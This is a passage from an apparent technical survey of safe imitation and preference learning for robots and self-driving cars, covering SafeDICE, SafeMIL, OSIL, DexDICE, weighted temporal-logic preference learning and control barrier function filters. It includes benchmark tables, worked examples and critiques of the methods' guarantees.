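Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated control tasks, with 10 to 80 bad demonstrations and 2,000 to 5,000 unlabelled ones. They compared it with plain cloning and three other methods. DWBC weights recorded actions with a classifier, PPL learns a reward that ranks unlabelled trajectories above bad ones, and DExperts trains the policy to make the bad actions less likely. SafeDICE had a lower average cost than all four on every task. The table also includes COptiDICE, which learned from the true rewards and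 costs. The percentages in the table show how often a run broke the limit.

| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | COptiDICE | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 184.4 (48%) | 154.9 (34%) | 97.6 (6%) | 72.0 |
| Walker | 152.3 (22%) | 68.9 (0%) | 77.9 (1%) | 56.1 |
| Quadruped | 178.1 (38%) | 148.2 (24%) | 130.2 (16%) | 97.0 |
| Goal | 51.5 (38%) | 39.5 (21%) | 48.8 (32%) | 13.8 |
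| Button | 98.2 (49%) | 70.7 (30%) | 111.1 (58%) | 12.1 |

SafeDICE aims to recover the policy behind the safe demonstrations, but it came close only on Walker. Its cost was almost three times that of the safe demonstrations on Goal and almost six times on Button. Its returns were within about two points of plain cloning's on a scale of roughly 100, except on Button, where SafeDICE scored 71.5 and plain cloning scored 88.6. The safe demonstrations for Button had earned little reward.

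### When nobody marks the unsafe moment

A ten-minute trajectory marked "bad" may contain only two dangerous seconds. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) finds such moments through multiple instance learning, which compares groups of trajectories. One group contains only bad trajectories, and the other is a random sample of unlabelled ones. If a fraction $q$ of the unlabelled trajectories are good, a sample of $K$ includes at least one good trajectory with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. For $q=0.5$ and $K=8$, this is 99.6%.

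SafeMIL trains a network to assign each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1. It adds up the costs along each trajectory, averages the totals within each group, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to push the bad group's average above the other's. Raising the cost of pairs that appear equally often in both groups doesn't separate the averages, so the network has to put high costs on pairs that are more common in the bad trajectories.

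Finally, SafeMIL clones the unlabelled trajectories, weighting each by $e^{-\hat C/\beta}$, where $\hat C$ is the trajectory's learned total cost. The experiments use $\beta=0.5$, so raising a trajectory's cost by 1 cuts its weight to about a seventh.

The experiments used clips of five or ten steps in groups of 128. Large groups matter because most clips from a bad trip look harmless. Suppose one clip in 20 from the bad trips shows a driver running a red light, and half the unlabelled trips are equally bad while the rest are safe. If the learner compares one clip from a bad trip with one unlabelled clip, usually neither shows a violation, and the clip from the bad trip is worse only about 5% of the time. With 128 clips in each group, the group from the bad trips contains more violations about 80% of the time.

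Burnwal and colleagues prove that the bad group has the higher true cost with probability $1-(1-q)^K$, but they assume that all bad trajectories cost about the same. If some cost 1 and others 9, two bad trajectories can total 2 while a good one and a bad one total 9. The theorem also covers only whether the training comparisons are correct and does not bound the cost of the policy that SafeMIL learns.

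SafeMIL was tested on six tasks from DSRL, a collection of recordings for safe reinforcement learning research, with 50 bad and 200 unlabelled trajectories per task. In three tasks a simulated robot must move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other three it must avoid hazards. Each cell below gives the average cost minus COptiDICE's, then the return divided by COptiDICE's. T-REX-WBC learns from preferences, much as PPL does.

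| Task | Plain cloning | T-REX-WBC | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 / 0.97 | 9.3 / 0.96 | 6.9 / 0.97 | 1.2 / 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 / 0.87 | 60.4 / 0.80 | 142.6 / 0.88 | 10.2 / 0.87 |
| Ant | 38.5 / 1.00 | 25.7 / 0.99 | 41.0 / 1.01 | 0.9 / 0.95 |
| Circle | 83.4 / 1.08 | 4.8 / 0.88 | 65.4 / 1.04 | 39.2 / 0.94 |
| Goal | 10.3 / 1.70 | 11.0 / 1.59 | 11.1 / 1.75 | 5.6 / 1.46 |
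| Button | −10.7 / 1.02 | −15.1 / 0.90 | −11.1 / 1.08 | −10.3 / 0.95 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four tasks, but T-REX-WBC did much better on Circle. The negative numbers for Button mean that those policies had a lower cost than COptiDICE, not that they were safe. That comparison may not mean much, because COptiDICE had a higher cost than plain cloning on the similar Button task in Jang and colleagues' tests. The worst 20% of SafeMIL's Button runs had an average cost 97.2 higher than that of COptiDICE's average run.

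SafeDICE was clearly safer than plain cloning on only two of these tasks. Its formula assumes that all recorded behaviour is either good or bad, and the same researchers later blamed this assumption for its poor results. But the unlabelled trajectories in the SafeMIL tests came only from the quarters of the data with the lowest and highest safety costs, which should have suited SafeDICE. Having 200 unlabelled trajectories instead of thousands may have made its ratios harder to estimate, though nobody tested this.

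### Letting the policy depart from the recordings

SafeMIL can only change how much each recorded trajectory counts. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, let the policy depart from the recordings when another action looks safer. Their method also learns a cost by comparing clips, and it encourages the network to represent moments from the same clip similarly. It then trains a second network, a cost critic, to predict the total future cost of each action. The policy minimises

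$$-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[Q_{\hat c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]$$

The first term is ordinary cloning of the unlabelled data, and the second is the critic's prediction from the start of a trip. The penalty weight $\lambda$ increases when the policy chooses costlier actions than the recordings contain.

The unlabelled data can include trips of any cost. But although the original problem sets a limit on cost, the method trains the policy with only a penalty. The learned cost is also in arbitrary units, so a user can't ask for at most one violation in a thousand trips.

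Burnwal and colleagues prove a bound on lost reward, not on harm. If $\pi_U$ is the policy behind the unlabelled data, then

$$J_r(\pi)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi_U)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_U(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most that one action can change the expected return. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=1$ and a maximum divergence of 0.01, the loss is at most 20. Because the maximum over all states is hard to control, OSIL minimises an average over recorded states instead. The researchers argue that large differences in rare states matter little because the agent seldom visits them. But a policy that avoids the reckless parts of the recordings may visit other states more often than $\pi_U$ did.

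On the same six tasks, OSIL reportedly improved on the best alternative by a factor of nearly 2.8. These results can't be compared with the SafeMIL numbers because the two papers selected trajectories and scaled costs differently. OSIL's baselines did not include SafeMIL, so it isn't clear which is safer. The learned costs matched the true totals well on Walker, Ant and Circle, but only partly on the other three tasks. On Goal and Button, OSIL reached a low cost but earned less reward than a version that used the true costs.

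### Harms that the bad examples leave out

Suppose a driver behaves well in six of eight unlabelled trips, runs a red light in one and tailgates in another, but all the trips marked as bad involve running red lights. SafeDICE estimates $\hat\alpha=1/8$ and removes the red-light running. The tailgating trip then makes up one seventh of the remaining data instead of one eighth, so tailgating becomes more common than in plain cloning. SafeMIL could also make tailgating more common if its network doesn't assign a high cost to anything in that trip. Burnwal and colleagues warn that OSIL may fail to avoid a harm missing from the bad examples, and that the choice of examples can reflect human biases.

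SafeDICE may not remove a harm that is rare among the bad examples. Jang and colleagues tested it on a small grid with two unwanted routes, which appeared in different proportions in the labelled and unlabelled data. It avoided both routes, but its formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a quarter of the unlabelled trips run red lights and another quarter tailgate, while the bad examples contain nine trips that run red lights for every one that tailgates. Then $\hat\alpha=0.25/0.9\approx0.28$, which removes all the trips that run red lights but raises tailgating from 25% of trips to 31%.

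OSIL's performance on Circle fell as the number of bad examples dropped from 50 to 5, but it still outperformed the alternatives. It also outperformed them when 20% of the bad examples were mislabelled random trajectories. In a harder test, the bad examples included trajectories that had earned little reward, leaving high-cost behaviour underrepresented. No method learned a safe policy in either task tested this way.

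### Marking what is safe instead

Subtracting bad examples leaves in place any behaviour that nobody thought to mark. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, do the opposite and allow only behaviour that careful demonstrators have shown. Their method uses careful demonstrations that may be slow, fast demonstrations that may be unsafe, and a large unlabelled set. It looks for the visit distribution $d$ that solves

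$$\min_d\ \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_{\text{fast}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{supp}(d)\subseteq\mathrm{supp}(d_{\text{careful}})$$

The support, $\mathrm{supp}(d)$, is the set of state-action pairs with nonzero probability under $d$. Restricting the policy to this set limits which actions it can take in each state, but not how often it takes them. If careful drivers take the ring road on one trip in ten and fast drivers always take it, the car can still take it every time.

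DexDICE estimates the careful drivers' support by training a classifier to tell their recordings from the unlabelled ones. One version of the ideal score is $d_{\text{careful}}/(d_{\text{careful}}+d_{\text{mix}})$. DexDICE accepts a pair if its score is above a threshold, chosen to keep the false-negative rate (the fraction of the careful drivers' own actions that it rejects) below $\kappa$. The benchmark tests used $\kappa=0.01$.

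In the safety theorem, the unsafe region is everything in the unlabelled data that careful drivers never do, so its ideal score is zero. If the classifier's error is at most 0.05 everywhere, no unsafe pair has an estimated score above 0.05. Suppose that 99.5% of careful driving has an ideal score above 0.1, and so an estimated score above 0.05. With $\kappa=0.01$ and enough data, the threshold is also above 0.05, so every unsafe pair fails the test and the false-positive rate is zero. Seo and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an ideal policy that uses only accepted pairs never enters the unsafe region.

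A small false-positive rate does not provide the same protection, because the policy may favour exactly the pairs that the classifier wrongly accepts. Suppose a fraction $u$ of the unlabelled data is in the unsafe region, and the policy visits no pair more than $W$ times as often as that data does. Then

$$d_\pi(\text{unsafe})\;\le\;W\,u\times\text{false-positive rate}$$

where the rate counts each unsafe pair in proportion to its frequency in the unlabelled data. With $W=20$, $u=0.5$ and a rate of 1%, the policy could spend 10% of its time in the unsafe region.

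The theorem requires the classifier to be accurate on every pair, but training mainly reduces its average error. The theorem also requires $\kappa$ to exceed the share of careful driving with low ideal scores, plus a margin of order $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ independent examples. Ten demonstrations of 1,000 steps each give $n=10{,}000$ and $1/\sqrt n=0.01$, so with $\kappa=0.01$ the condition fails unless the margin's constant factor is below 1. This calculation also counts every step as an independent example, although successive steps of a trip are not independent.

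### The policy that DexDICE actually produces

DexDICE extracts its final policy by weighted cloning, and this policy draws each action from a normal distribution. This distribution gives some probability to every range of actions, so the policy can't stay strictly within the accepted set. If the accepted steering angles extend two standard deviations on each side of the average, the policy steers outside them on 4.6% of steps. Over 100 independent steps, it has a 99% chance of doing so at least once.

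Seo and colleagues acknowledge this gap and reduce it by replacing each proposed action with one in the accepted set, which modestly lowers the return. But the search may fail to find such an action, and in some states there may be none.

They tested DexDICE on 38 simulated tasks, with ten careful and ten fast demonstrations per task. The baseline DemoDICE-S also tries to match how often the careful demonstrators do things, while the baseline TraC learns from estimated reward and cost labels. Each cell gives the average return, the average cost as a multiple of the limit, and the number of tasks within the limit.

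| Tasks | Cloning fast demonstrations | DemoDICE-S | TraC | DexDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21) | 0.46 / 1.99 / 3 | 0.27 / 0.68 / 18 | 0.19 / 0.86 / 14 | 0.37 / 0.71 / 17 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.57 / 1.47 / 1 | 0.46 / 1.02 / 5 | 0.35 / 0.53 / 6 | 0.59 / 0.63 / 7 |
| MetaDrive, driving (9) | 0.76 / 1.68 / 1 | 0.33 / 0.28 / 9 | 0.23 / 0.04 / 9 | 0.50 / 0.69 / 7 |

DexDICE stayed within the limit on 31 tasks, one fewer than DemoDICE-S, but it usually earned more reward. It had the best return among the safe methods on 19 tasks, compared with nine for DemoDICE-S. On the driving tasks, DemoDICE-S and TraC always stayed within the limit, while DexDICE exceeded it twice. DexDICE's average costs were also well above zero, so the measured costs did not match the theorem's guarantee of no unsafe visits.

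Seo and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot to cross an arena with two obstacles, using 114 joystick runs by one person. In ten trials, DexDICE always reached the goal, took 16.9 seconds on average and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from the careful runs alone took 36.0 seconds, failed twice and was too close 3.8% of the time. With only ten trials, DexDICE's true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

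### Undemonstrated behaviour and unsafe behaviour

The theorem counts anything that careful drivers never did as unsafe, which is often wrong. If none of them met a broken-down lorry, DexDICE has no evidence that driving around it is acceptable, and the car may wait behind it indefinitely. This caution can be dangerous in an emergency. A car skidding towards a pedestrian may need a sharp turn that no careful driver has ever had to make, and if it rejects the turn, the familiar actions that remain may all be unsafe.

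The theorem also assumes that everything careful drivers did was safe. In the simulated tasks, the researchers labelled a whole trajectory as safe if its total cost was below a threshold. Unless that threshold is zero, a trajectory labelled safe can contain unsafe steps. DexDICE may learn to repeat them, since the support constraint does not limit how often it uses an accepted action. If a careful driver passes a cyclist too closely once a year, the constraint could therefore allow the car to do so on every trip, unless the classifier's threshold rejects that rare action.

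A missing feature undermines this guarantee, as it does CoCoRL's. For example, if the state omits road conditions, the method treats a speed recorded on dry roads as acceptable on ice.

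## Learning driving preferences inside fixed safety rules

A learner that learns what is safe from examples can miss any harm the examples leave out. Traffic law already covers many such harms, so a designer can write down the rules and have the learner infer only the user's preferences within them. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) do this for self-driving cars in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*. They write the rules as a formula with adjustable weights, then learn the weights by asking the user which of two trajectories they prefer. A trajectory that breaks the rules scores lower than one that satisfies them by some margin, whatever the weights.

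They give two reasons for not simply copying the user's driving. Drivers sometimes prefer a rolling stop at a stop sign, which is illegal. Surveys have also found that people tend to want a self-driving car to drive differently than they do.

### Measuring the margin to a violation

The formulas are written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules about quantities that change over time. STL builds formulas from inequalities, joined by words such as "and", "always" and "until". For example, $d\ge2$ might mean that a pedestrian is at least 2 metres away. A trajectory's robustness is a number that measures how far the trajectory is from breaking the formula, or how badly it breaks it.

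| Part of the formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| $f(s_t)\ge0$ | The margin $f(s_t)$ |
| not $\varphi$ | Minus the robustness of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ | The smaller of the two values |
| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | The larger of the two values |
| always $\varphi$ | The smallest value over time |
| eventually $\varphi$ | The largest value over time |

Suppose a car's distance $d$ from a pedestrian is 6, 3.5, 2.4 and then 4 metres. The margins for $d\ge2$ are 4, 1.5, 0.4 and 2, so the robustness of "always $d\ge2$" is the smallest margin, 0.4.

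A trajectory with positive robustness satisfies the rules, and one with negative robustness breaks them. Zero robustness can mean either, because when $d$ is exactly 2 metres, "$d\ge2$" and "not $d\ge2$" both have zero robustness, but only the first is true.

The weighted version of the logic multiplies each value by a positive weight before taking the smallest or largest. "Always" and "eventually" have a separate weight for each time step, so a margin can count for more at one moment than at another.

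### Why weights cannot make an unsafe trajectory win

Suppose a formula requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian and to obey the speed limit. If the margins are $m_1$ and $m_2$, the weighted robustness is

$$r=\min(w_1m_1,\;w_2m_2)$$

| Trajectory | Distance margin (m) | Speed margin (m/s) | Score with weights (1, 3) | Score with weights (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
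| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.1 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Weights of (1, 3) favour A, which gives the pedestrian more room, while (3, 1) favour B, which stays further below the speed limit. A larger weight makes a rule less likely to determine the minimum, so the choice between safe trajectories tends to depend on the rule with the smaller weight.

C drives very slowly but passes 10 cm too close to the pedestrian. Its score is $-0.1w_1$, which is negative for any positive weights. A weighted sum of the margins would not guarantee a negative score. With weights of (1, 3), it would give C $-0.1+15=14.9$ and A only 1.1.

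The proof for longer formulas starts from the inequalities and works outwards:

1. The margins of the inequalities have no weights, so their signs are fixed.
2. "Not" reverses a sign, with or without weights.
3. Multiplying a value by a positive weight leaves its sign unchanged.
4. The sign of the smallest or largest of several values depends only on their signs. For example, the smallest is positive exactly when all of them are.

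At every step, the weighted value therefore has the same sign as the unweighted one when the minimum and maximum are exact. One of the training methods uses smooth approximations instead, and Karagulle and colleagues warn that too much smoothing may break the guarantee.

Rules that demand an exact value need special treatment. For example, a full stop requires both $v\ge0$ and $-v\ge0$, so its robustness is $-|v|$, which is never above zero. All trajectories that obey the rule would then tie at zero, whatever the weights. The researchers instead use a signal that is $+\infty$ when the car is stationary and $-\infty$ when it is moving. This signal does not affect the ranking of legal stops, but it gives a rolling stop a score of $-\infty$.

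### Learning the weights from comparisons

The learner searches for weights that rank the preferred trajectory first in as many pairs as possible. If the user prefers an illegal trajectory to a legal one, no weights can match that preference, so the learner fits as many of the other pairs as it can.

Doubling all the weights at the top level of the formula doubles every score, so the ranking stays the same. A similar rescaling works at each lower level, so the learner only needs to search weights between 0 and 1. The simplest method tries 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best.

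Eight people took part in a study with two simulated scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. In each scenario they compared 50 pairs of trajectories, all of which obeyed the rules. The researchers trained each method on 35 pairs, tested it on the other 15 and repeated this for ten random splits. The alternatives were a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. Both used the frequencies in each trajectory's signals and its unweighted robustness. The table shows how often each method predicted the participant's choice.

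| Method | Stop sign: training | Stop sign: test | Pedestrian: training | Pedestrian: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random search | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Weighted formula, gradient search | 80.2% | 72.4% | not run | not run |
| Bradley-Terry | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| SVM | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Gradient search was too slow for the pedestrian formula. The other differences are small for a study of eight people, but they suggest that restricting the learner to a formula reduced accuracy only slightly. All the methods made worse predictions for participants who answered repeated questions inconsistently.

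The alternatives did much worse when one of the two trajectories was illegal. The researchers trained each method on one participant's 50 stop-sign comparisons and tested it on 100 pairs of a legal and an illegal trajectory. The weighted formula always chose the legal one, while Bradley-Terry did so 40% of the time and the SVM 31%. Adding 50 legal-illegal pairs to the training data raised Bradley-Terry to 87% and the SVM to 100%. The test after this addition used only 50 pairs, so at 95% confidence the SVM's true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

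The formula's perfect score follows from the proof, so the test mainly shows what can go wrong without such a proof. A fairer competitor, which the study did not include, would discard every trajectory with negative robustness and rank the rest with Bradley-Terry. It would have the same guarantee. The weighted formula has another advantage because a controller can use its score directly to plan a trajectory.

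### Choosing which questions to ask

Answering fifty comparisons can be tiring, so Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, reduce the number by choosing each question based on the previous answers. Their method starts with a random list of candidate weights, all equally probable. After each answer, it updates the probabilities much as Bayesian reward learning does, with weighted robustness as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. It then selects the question expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

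The method stops when one candidate reaches 99% probability or no questions are left. In simulations where the user answered without errors and the true weights were among the candidates, it needed a median of 10 questions, compared with about 25 when questions were chosen at random.

They also bound how badly the most probable candidate can fit the answers. Suppose every candidate predicts a choice between two trajectories with probability at least $1-u$. After $L$ questions, a candidate that matches every answer has a likelihood of at least $(1-u)^L$, while one that gets $N$ answers wrong has at most $u^N$. The second can be the more probable only if $u^N\ge(1-u)^L$, which means that it agrees with the first on at least a fraction

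$$1-\frac{\ln(1-u)}{\ln u}$$

of the questions. With $u=0.36$, the value in their study, this is 56%, so the chosen candidate could get up to 5 of 12 answers wrong. The argument also needs at least one candidate that matches every answer, which is unlikely if the user is inconsistent.

The results with real people were better than this bound. Eleven participants in a driving simulator compared trajectories that professional racing drivers had recorded for two scenarios, a pedestrian crossing and overtaking on a motorway. With at most 12 questions per scenario, the learned weights matched 94% of the answers.

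Participants then answered three questions comparing the top-ranked trajectory with the lowest-ranked one, the middle one and a random one. They agreed with the learned ranking 79% of the time, or 86% where the learner had reached its confidence threshold. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, the comparison with the lowest-ranked trajectory should be easy, and the 79% comes from only 63 answers.

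### Turning the search into a linear program

Random search may miss the best weights. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) replace it with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a solver can find the best solution and prove that no other is better. However, the original problem is not linear, because weights at different levels of a formula multiply each other.

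Logarithms turn products into sums, but only for positive numbers, so the method first prunes the parts of the formula that cannot affect the score. Suppose a rule requires a quantity $x$ to be between 0 and 5 at some point during times 3 to 5, and $x$ is −1, 4 and 2 at those times. The margin at each time is the smaller of $x$ and $5-x$, which gives −1, 1 and 2. Because the trajectory satisfies the rule, the −1 cannot be the largest value under any positive weights, so the method removes it.

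The part for time 4 has the weighted value $w_4\min(4w_a,\,w_b)$. Its logarithm is

$$\ln w_4+\min(\ln w_a+\ln4,\;\ln w_b)$$

The solver treats $\ln w_4$, $\ln w_a$ and $\ln w_b$ as its unknowns, so only sums remain. Binary variables record which term is the smallest or largest. Logarithms preserve order, so the ranking of trajectories stays the same. If a trajectory breaks the rules, the method removes the positive parts instead, takes logarithms of the absolute values, and swaps minimum and maximum.

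The paper also covers rankings and demonstrations. A ranking of $P$ trajectories becomes $P(P-1)/2$ comparisons. For demonstrations, the method searches for weights that give the demonstrated trajectories the highest total score.

The learner can learn very little from that objective alone. Raising a weight never lowers the score of a trajectory that follows the rules, so setting all the weights to their maximum is always optimal. If a user demonstrates A from the earlier example and the maximum is 1, the learner can choose weights of (1, 1), under which A and B tie at 0.2. A penalty on large weights, which the paper allows, can break the tie. Weights of (0.4, 1) still give A a score of 0.2 but lower B's to 0.08.

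However, a sum of scores is not linear in the logarithms of the weights, so this objective does not fit the linear program directly. The paper's experiments use only comparisons and rankings.

### Robot routes and Formula 1 races

In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions within ten seconds and reach a third in the next ten, while avoiding an unsafe square. The researchers built three sets of preferences over the same five pairs of trajectories: a starting set, one with a single preference reversed and one with all five reversed. The learned weights led to a different route in each case, so reversing even one preference could change the robot's behaviour. No users took part, so the experiment does not show whether anyone would have liked the routes.

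The second experiment used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula covered starting position, lap times, pit stops, laps completed and the gap to the car ahead, none of which are safety rules. The aim was to see whether the weights could explain the finishing order. The researchers trained on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and tested on the 2025 race. The table gives the percentage of pairs of cars ranked in the right order.

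| Cars and formula | Random search: training / test | Linear program: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | 86.7 / 82.5 | 92.9 / 81.7 |
| All cars | 81.2 / 78.8 | 85.3 / 85.3 |
| Finishers only, no lap-time rule | 86.7 / 82.5 | 93.9 / 81.7 |
| All cars, no lap-time rule | 81.3 / 78.9 | 90.2 / 64.7 |

The linear program always fitted the training races better, but it predicted the 2025 race better in only one of the four cases. In the last row it overfitted badly. An optimal solution matches as many recorded choices as possible, which does not guarantee good predictions. The solver also had a four-hour limit, so these solutions may not be optimal.

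### Preferences the formula cannot express

Some preferences cannot be learned even with unlimited questions. In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) study which rankings a weighted formula can produce. One example has two rules joined by "and" and four trajectories with margins (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Of the 24 possible rankings, the paper lists seven that some choice of weights can achieve.

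The correct number of rankings appears to be six. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, and each pair of trajectories changes order at most once as the ratio goes from one extreme to the other. Four trajectories form six pairs, so there can be at most seven rankings. Two of the pairs both change order when the weights are equal, which leaves six.

All of these rankings put one of the two middle trajectories in the top two. The formula therefore can't represent a user who likes a large margin on either rule and dislikes a compromise. Writing the same formula twice, joined by "or", fixes this. The same trajectories remain legal, but each copy has its own weights, and together they can produce all 24 rankings. Joining the copies with "and" does not help, because the smaller of two minimums is still a single minimum.

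As with the missing features in earlier methods, the learner can't represent a preference for keeping left if no inequality includes the car's position in its lane. In the simulator study, Karagulle and colleagues added limits on acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) that any reasonable driver would meet, and the extra margins gave the learner more ways to represent preferences. But breaching these comfort limits violates the formula, just as driving too close to a pedestrian does.

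### Rules, sensors and controllers

The proof shows that weights can't override the formula, but the formula itself could still be wrong. The simulator study describes its overtaking scenario as having an enforced speed limit, but the printed formula doesn't include one, so a car could overtake at twice the limit and still have a positive score.

The formulas in the 2024 questionnaire study have a similar problem. The pedestrian formula treats a position below $x_{\text{cross}}$ as before the crossing, while the stop-sign formula requires the car to stop where $x\ge x_{\text{stop}}$. Unless the two scenarios measure position in opposite directions, the second formula requires the car to stop at or beyond the sign. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs experts to write the formulas. Other methods reduce this work by learning the limits from users, but the learned limits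 can also be wrong.

The measurements must also be accurate, and some weights can favour trajectories that barely satisfy the rules. With weights of (100, 1), margins of 1 cm from the pedestrian limit and 0.5 m/s from the speed limit give a score of 0.5, while margins of 40 cm and 0.4 m/s give only 0.4. The learner would rank the first trajectory higher, even though a 2 cm sensor error could hide an actual violation. In the simulator study, adding a little noise to one participant's fourth-ranked trajectory made it break the rules. A designer can allow for such errors by requiring a distance of 2.2 metres where the real limit is 2 metres.

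The formulas check the rules only at separate moments, which are one second apart in the robot experiment. The unsafe square there spans 3 to 6 on both axes. A robot that moves in a straight line from (2.9, 5) to (4, 6.1) is outside the square at both moments but passes through its corner in between.

Finally, the controller has to find a trajectory that follows the rules. If a trajectory with positive robustness exists, maximising the score will find a legal one, provided the solver succeeds and the car follows the plan closely enough. If every option breaks a rule, all scores are negative and the weights determine which rule the car breaks.

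The weights can then have the opposite effect of what the user wanted. Suppose a car can either pass 0.5 metres too close to a pedestrian while driving 1 m/s below the speed limit, or exceed the limit by 0.2 m/s and keep 1 metre of spare distance. A user who preferred A to B cares more about distance, and weights of (1, 3) fit that choice. Under these weights, passing too close scores −0.5 and speeding scores −0.6, so the controller passes too close. Multiplying the speed margin by 3 makes it less likely to decide the score when the car is under the limit, but also makes speeding count for more.

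Comparisons between legal trajectories don't show the learner which rule the user would rather break. A controller that requires a positive score avoids using the weights for this choice, but it has no plan when every available trajectory breaks a rule. The designer must therefore write a separate fallback that ranks the rules by how much harm a violation would cause.

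## Robot controllers and assistive controls that keep to a user's limits

Temporal logic rules, like those in the previous section, score a whole trajectory. A robot arm working beside a person also needs a check on every command, because the person may reach across its path at any moment. A safety filter between the policy and the motors provides this check. It passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces each unsafe command with a similar safe one.

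### Slowing an arm near a person

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, which gives every state $s$ a number $h(s)$. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, list three requirements:

1. $h(s)\ge0$ in every safe state.
2. $h(s)<0$ in every dangerous state.
3. Wherever $h(s)\ge0$, the policy's action leads to a next state $s'$ with

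$$\frac{h(s')-h(s)}{\Delta t}+\alpha\big(h(s)\big)\ge0$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time between commands, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. If $\alpha(h)=ah$ for a constant $a$, the inequality becomes $h(s')\ge(1-a\Delta t)\,h(s)$, so $h$ can fall by at most a fraction $a\Delta t$ at each step. If $a\Delta t\le1$, a robot that starts in a safe state never reaches a negative value of $h$.

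Suppose an arm must stay at least 20 cm from a person's hand, so $h$ is the distance minus 20 cm. The arm receives five commands a second, and $a$ is 2 per second. If the hand is still, the inequality limits the arm's approach speed to $2h$ per second. The policy itself always commands an approach speed of 40 cm/s.

| Time (s) | Distance (cm) | $h$ (cm) | Speed limit (cm/s) | Speed after filtering (cm/s) |
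|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 52 | 32 | 64 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 44 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 29.6 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.8 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

The filter has no effect until the arm is within 40 cm of the hand. After that the arm slows down, and the distance approaches 20 cm without reaching it.

This guarantee covers every state where $h$ is zero or more, including states no one has demonstrated. But it depends on a correct model of how the robot and the person move. If the hand moves towards the arm at 30 cm/s when $h$ is 10 cm, the arm must back away at 10 cm/s. When $h$ reaches zero, the arm must back away at 30 cm/s. If the arm's top speed is 25 cm/s, no command satisfies the inequality at that point.

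The constant $a$ also has to suit the command rate. With $a=6$, the arm could approach the limit at 30 cm/s when $h$ is 5 cm. It would then move 6 cm before the next command and end up 1 cm past the limit.

The function $h$ must subtract the arm's stopping distance as well as the 20 cm. For example, an arm moving at 100 cm/s that can brake at 200 cm/s² needs 25 cm to stop.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) tests a different kind of filter on a simulated racing car. Before passing on a command, the filter predicts whether the car could still stay on the track by braking and steering towards the centre line. The racing controller broke the track limits in 31 of 120 runs on its own and in none with the filter, while its average lap time rose only from 5.171 to 5.219 seconds.

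### Showing the robot where the limit is

A designer chose the 20 cm distance in the arm example, but people differ in how close they will let a robot come. Yang and colleagues' method, SECURE, learns the barrier function from the user.

SECURE treats every state in the user's task demonstrations as safe. It also needs examples of danger, but nobody should have to demonstrate a collision. The user therefore shows "near-dangerous" states, which surround the dangerous ones so that the robot would have to pass through them first. For instance, the user might hold an arm as close to the stationary robot as they would ever want it to be. A neural network then learns $h$ by minimising

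$$\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{safe}}\max(-h(s),0)\;+\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{near-dangerous}}\max(h(s),0)$$

This loss penalises negative values in safe states and positive values in near-dangerous ones. A function that is zero everywhere also has zero loss, so a low loss alone does not show that the network separates the two sets.

Once it has learned $h$, SECURE filters the policy's actions as follows:

1. It samples a batch of actions from the policy and uses a model of the robot to predict where each would lead.
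2. It keeps the actions that satisfy the barrier inequality.
3. If more than a set share of the batch passes (10% in the experiments), it averages the safe actions, because the average should reflect what the policy was trying to do. If the average itself fails the test, it uses the safe action closest to the average.
4. If too few actions pass, it samples again with more variation, mainly along the directions that lead to danger. If moving towards the person is unsafe, this produces more actions that approach slowly or back away.

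As printed, the averaging formula divides by the number of sampled actions instead of the number of safe ones. If 20 of 100 sampled actions are safe, the result is a fifth of their average, so the robot would move more slowly than intended.

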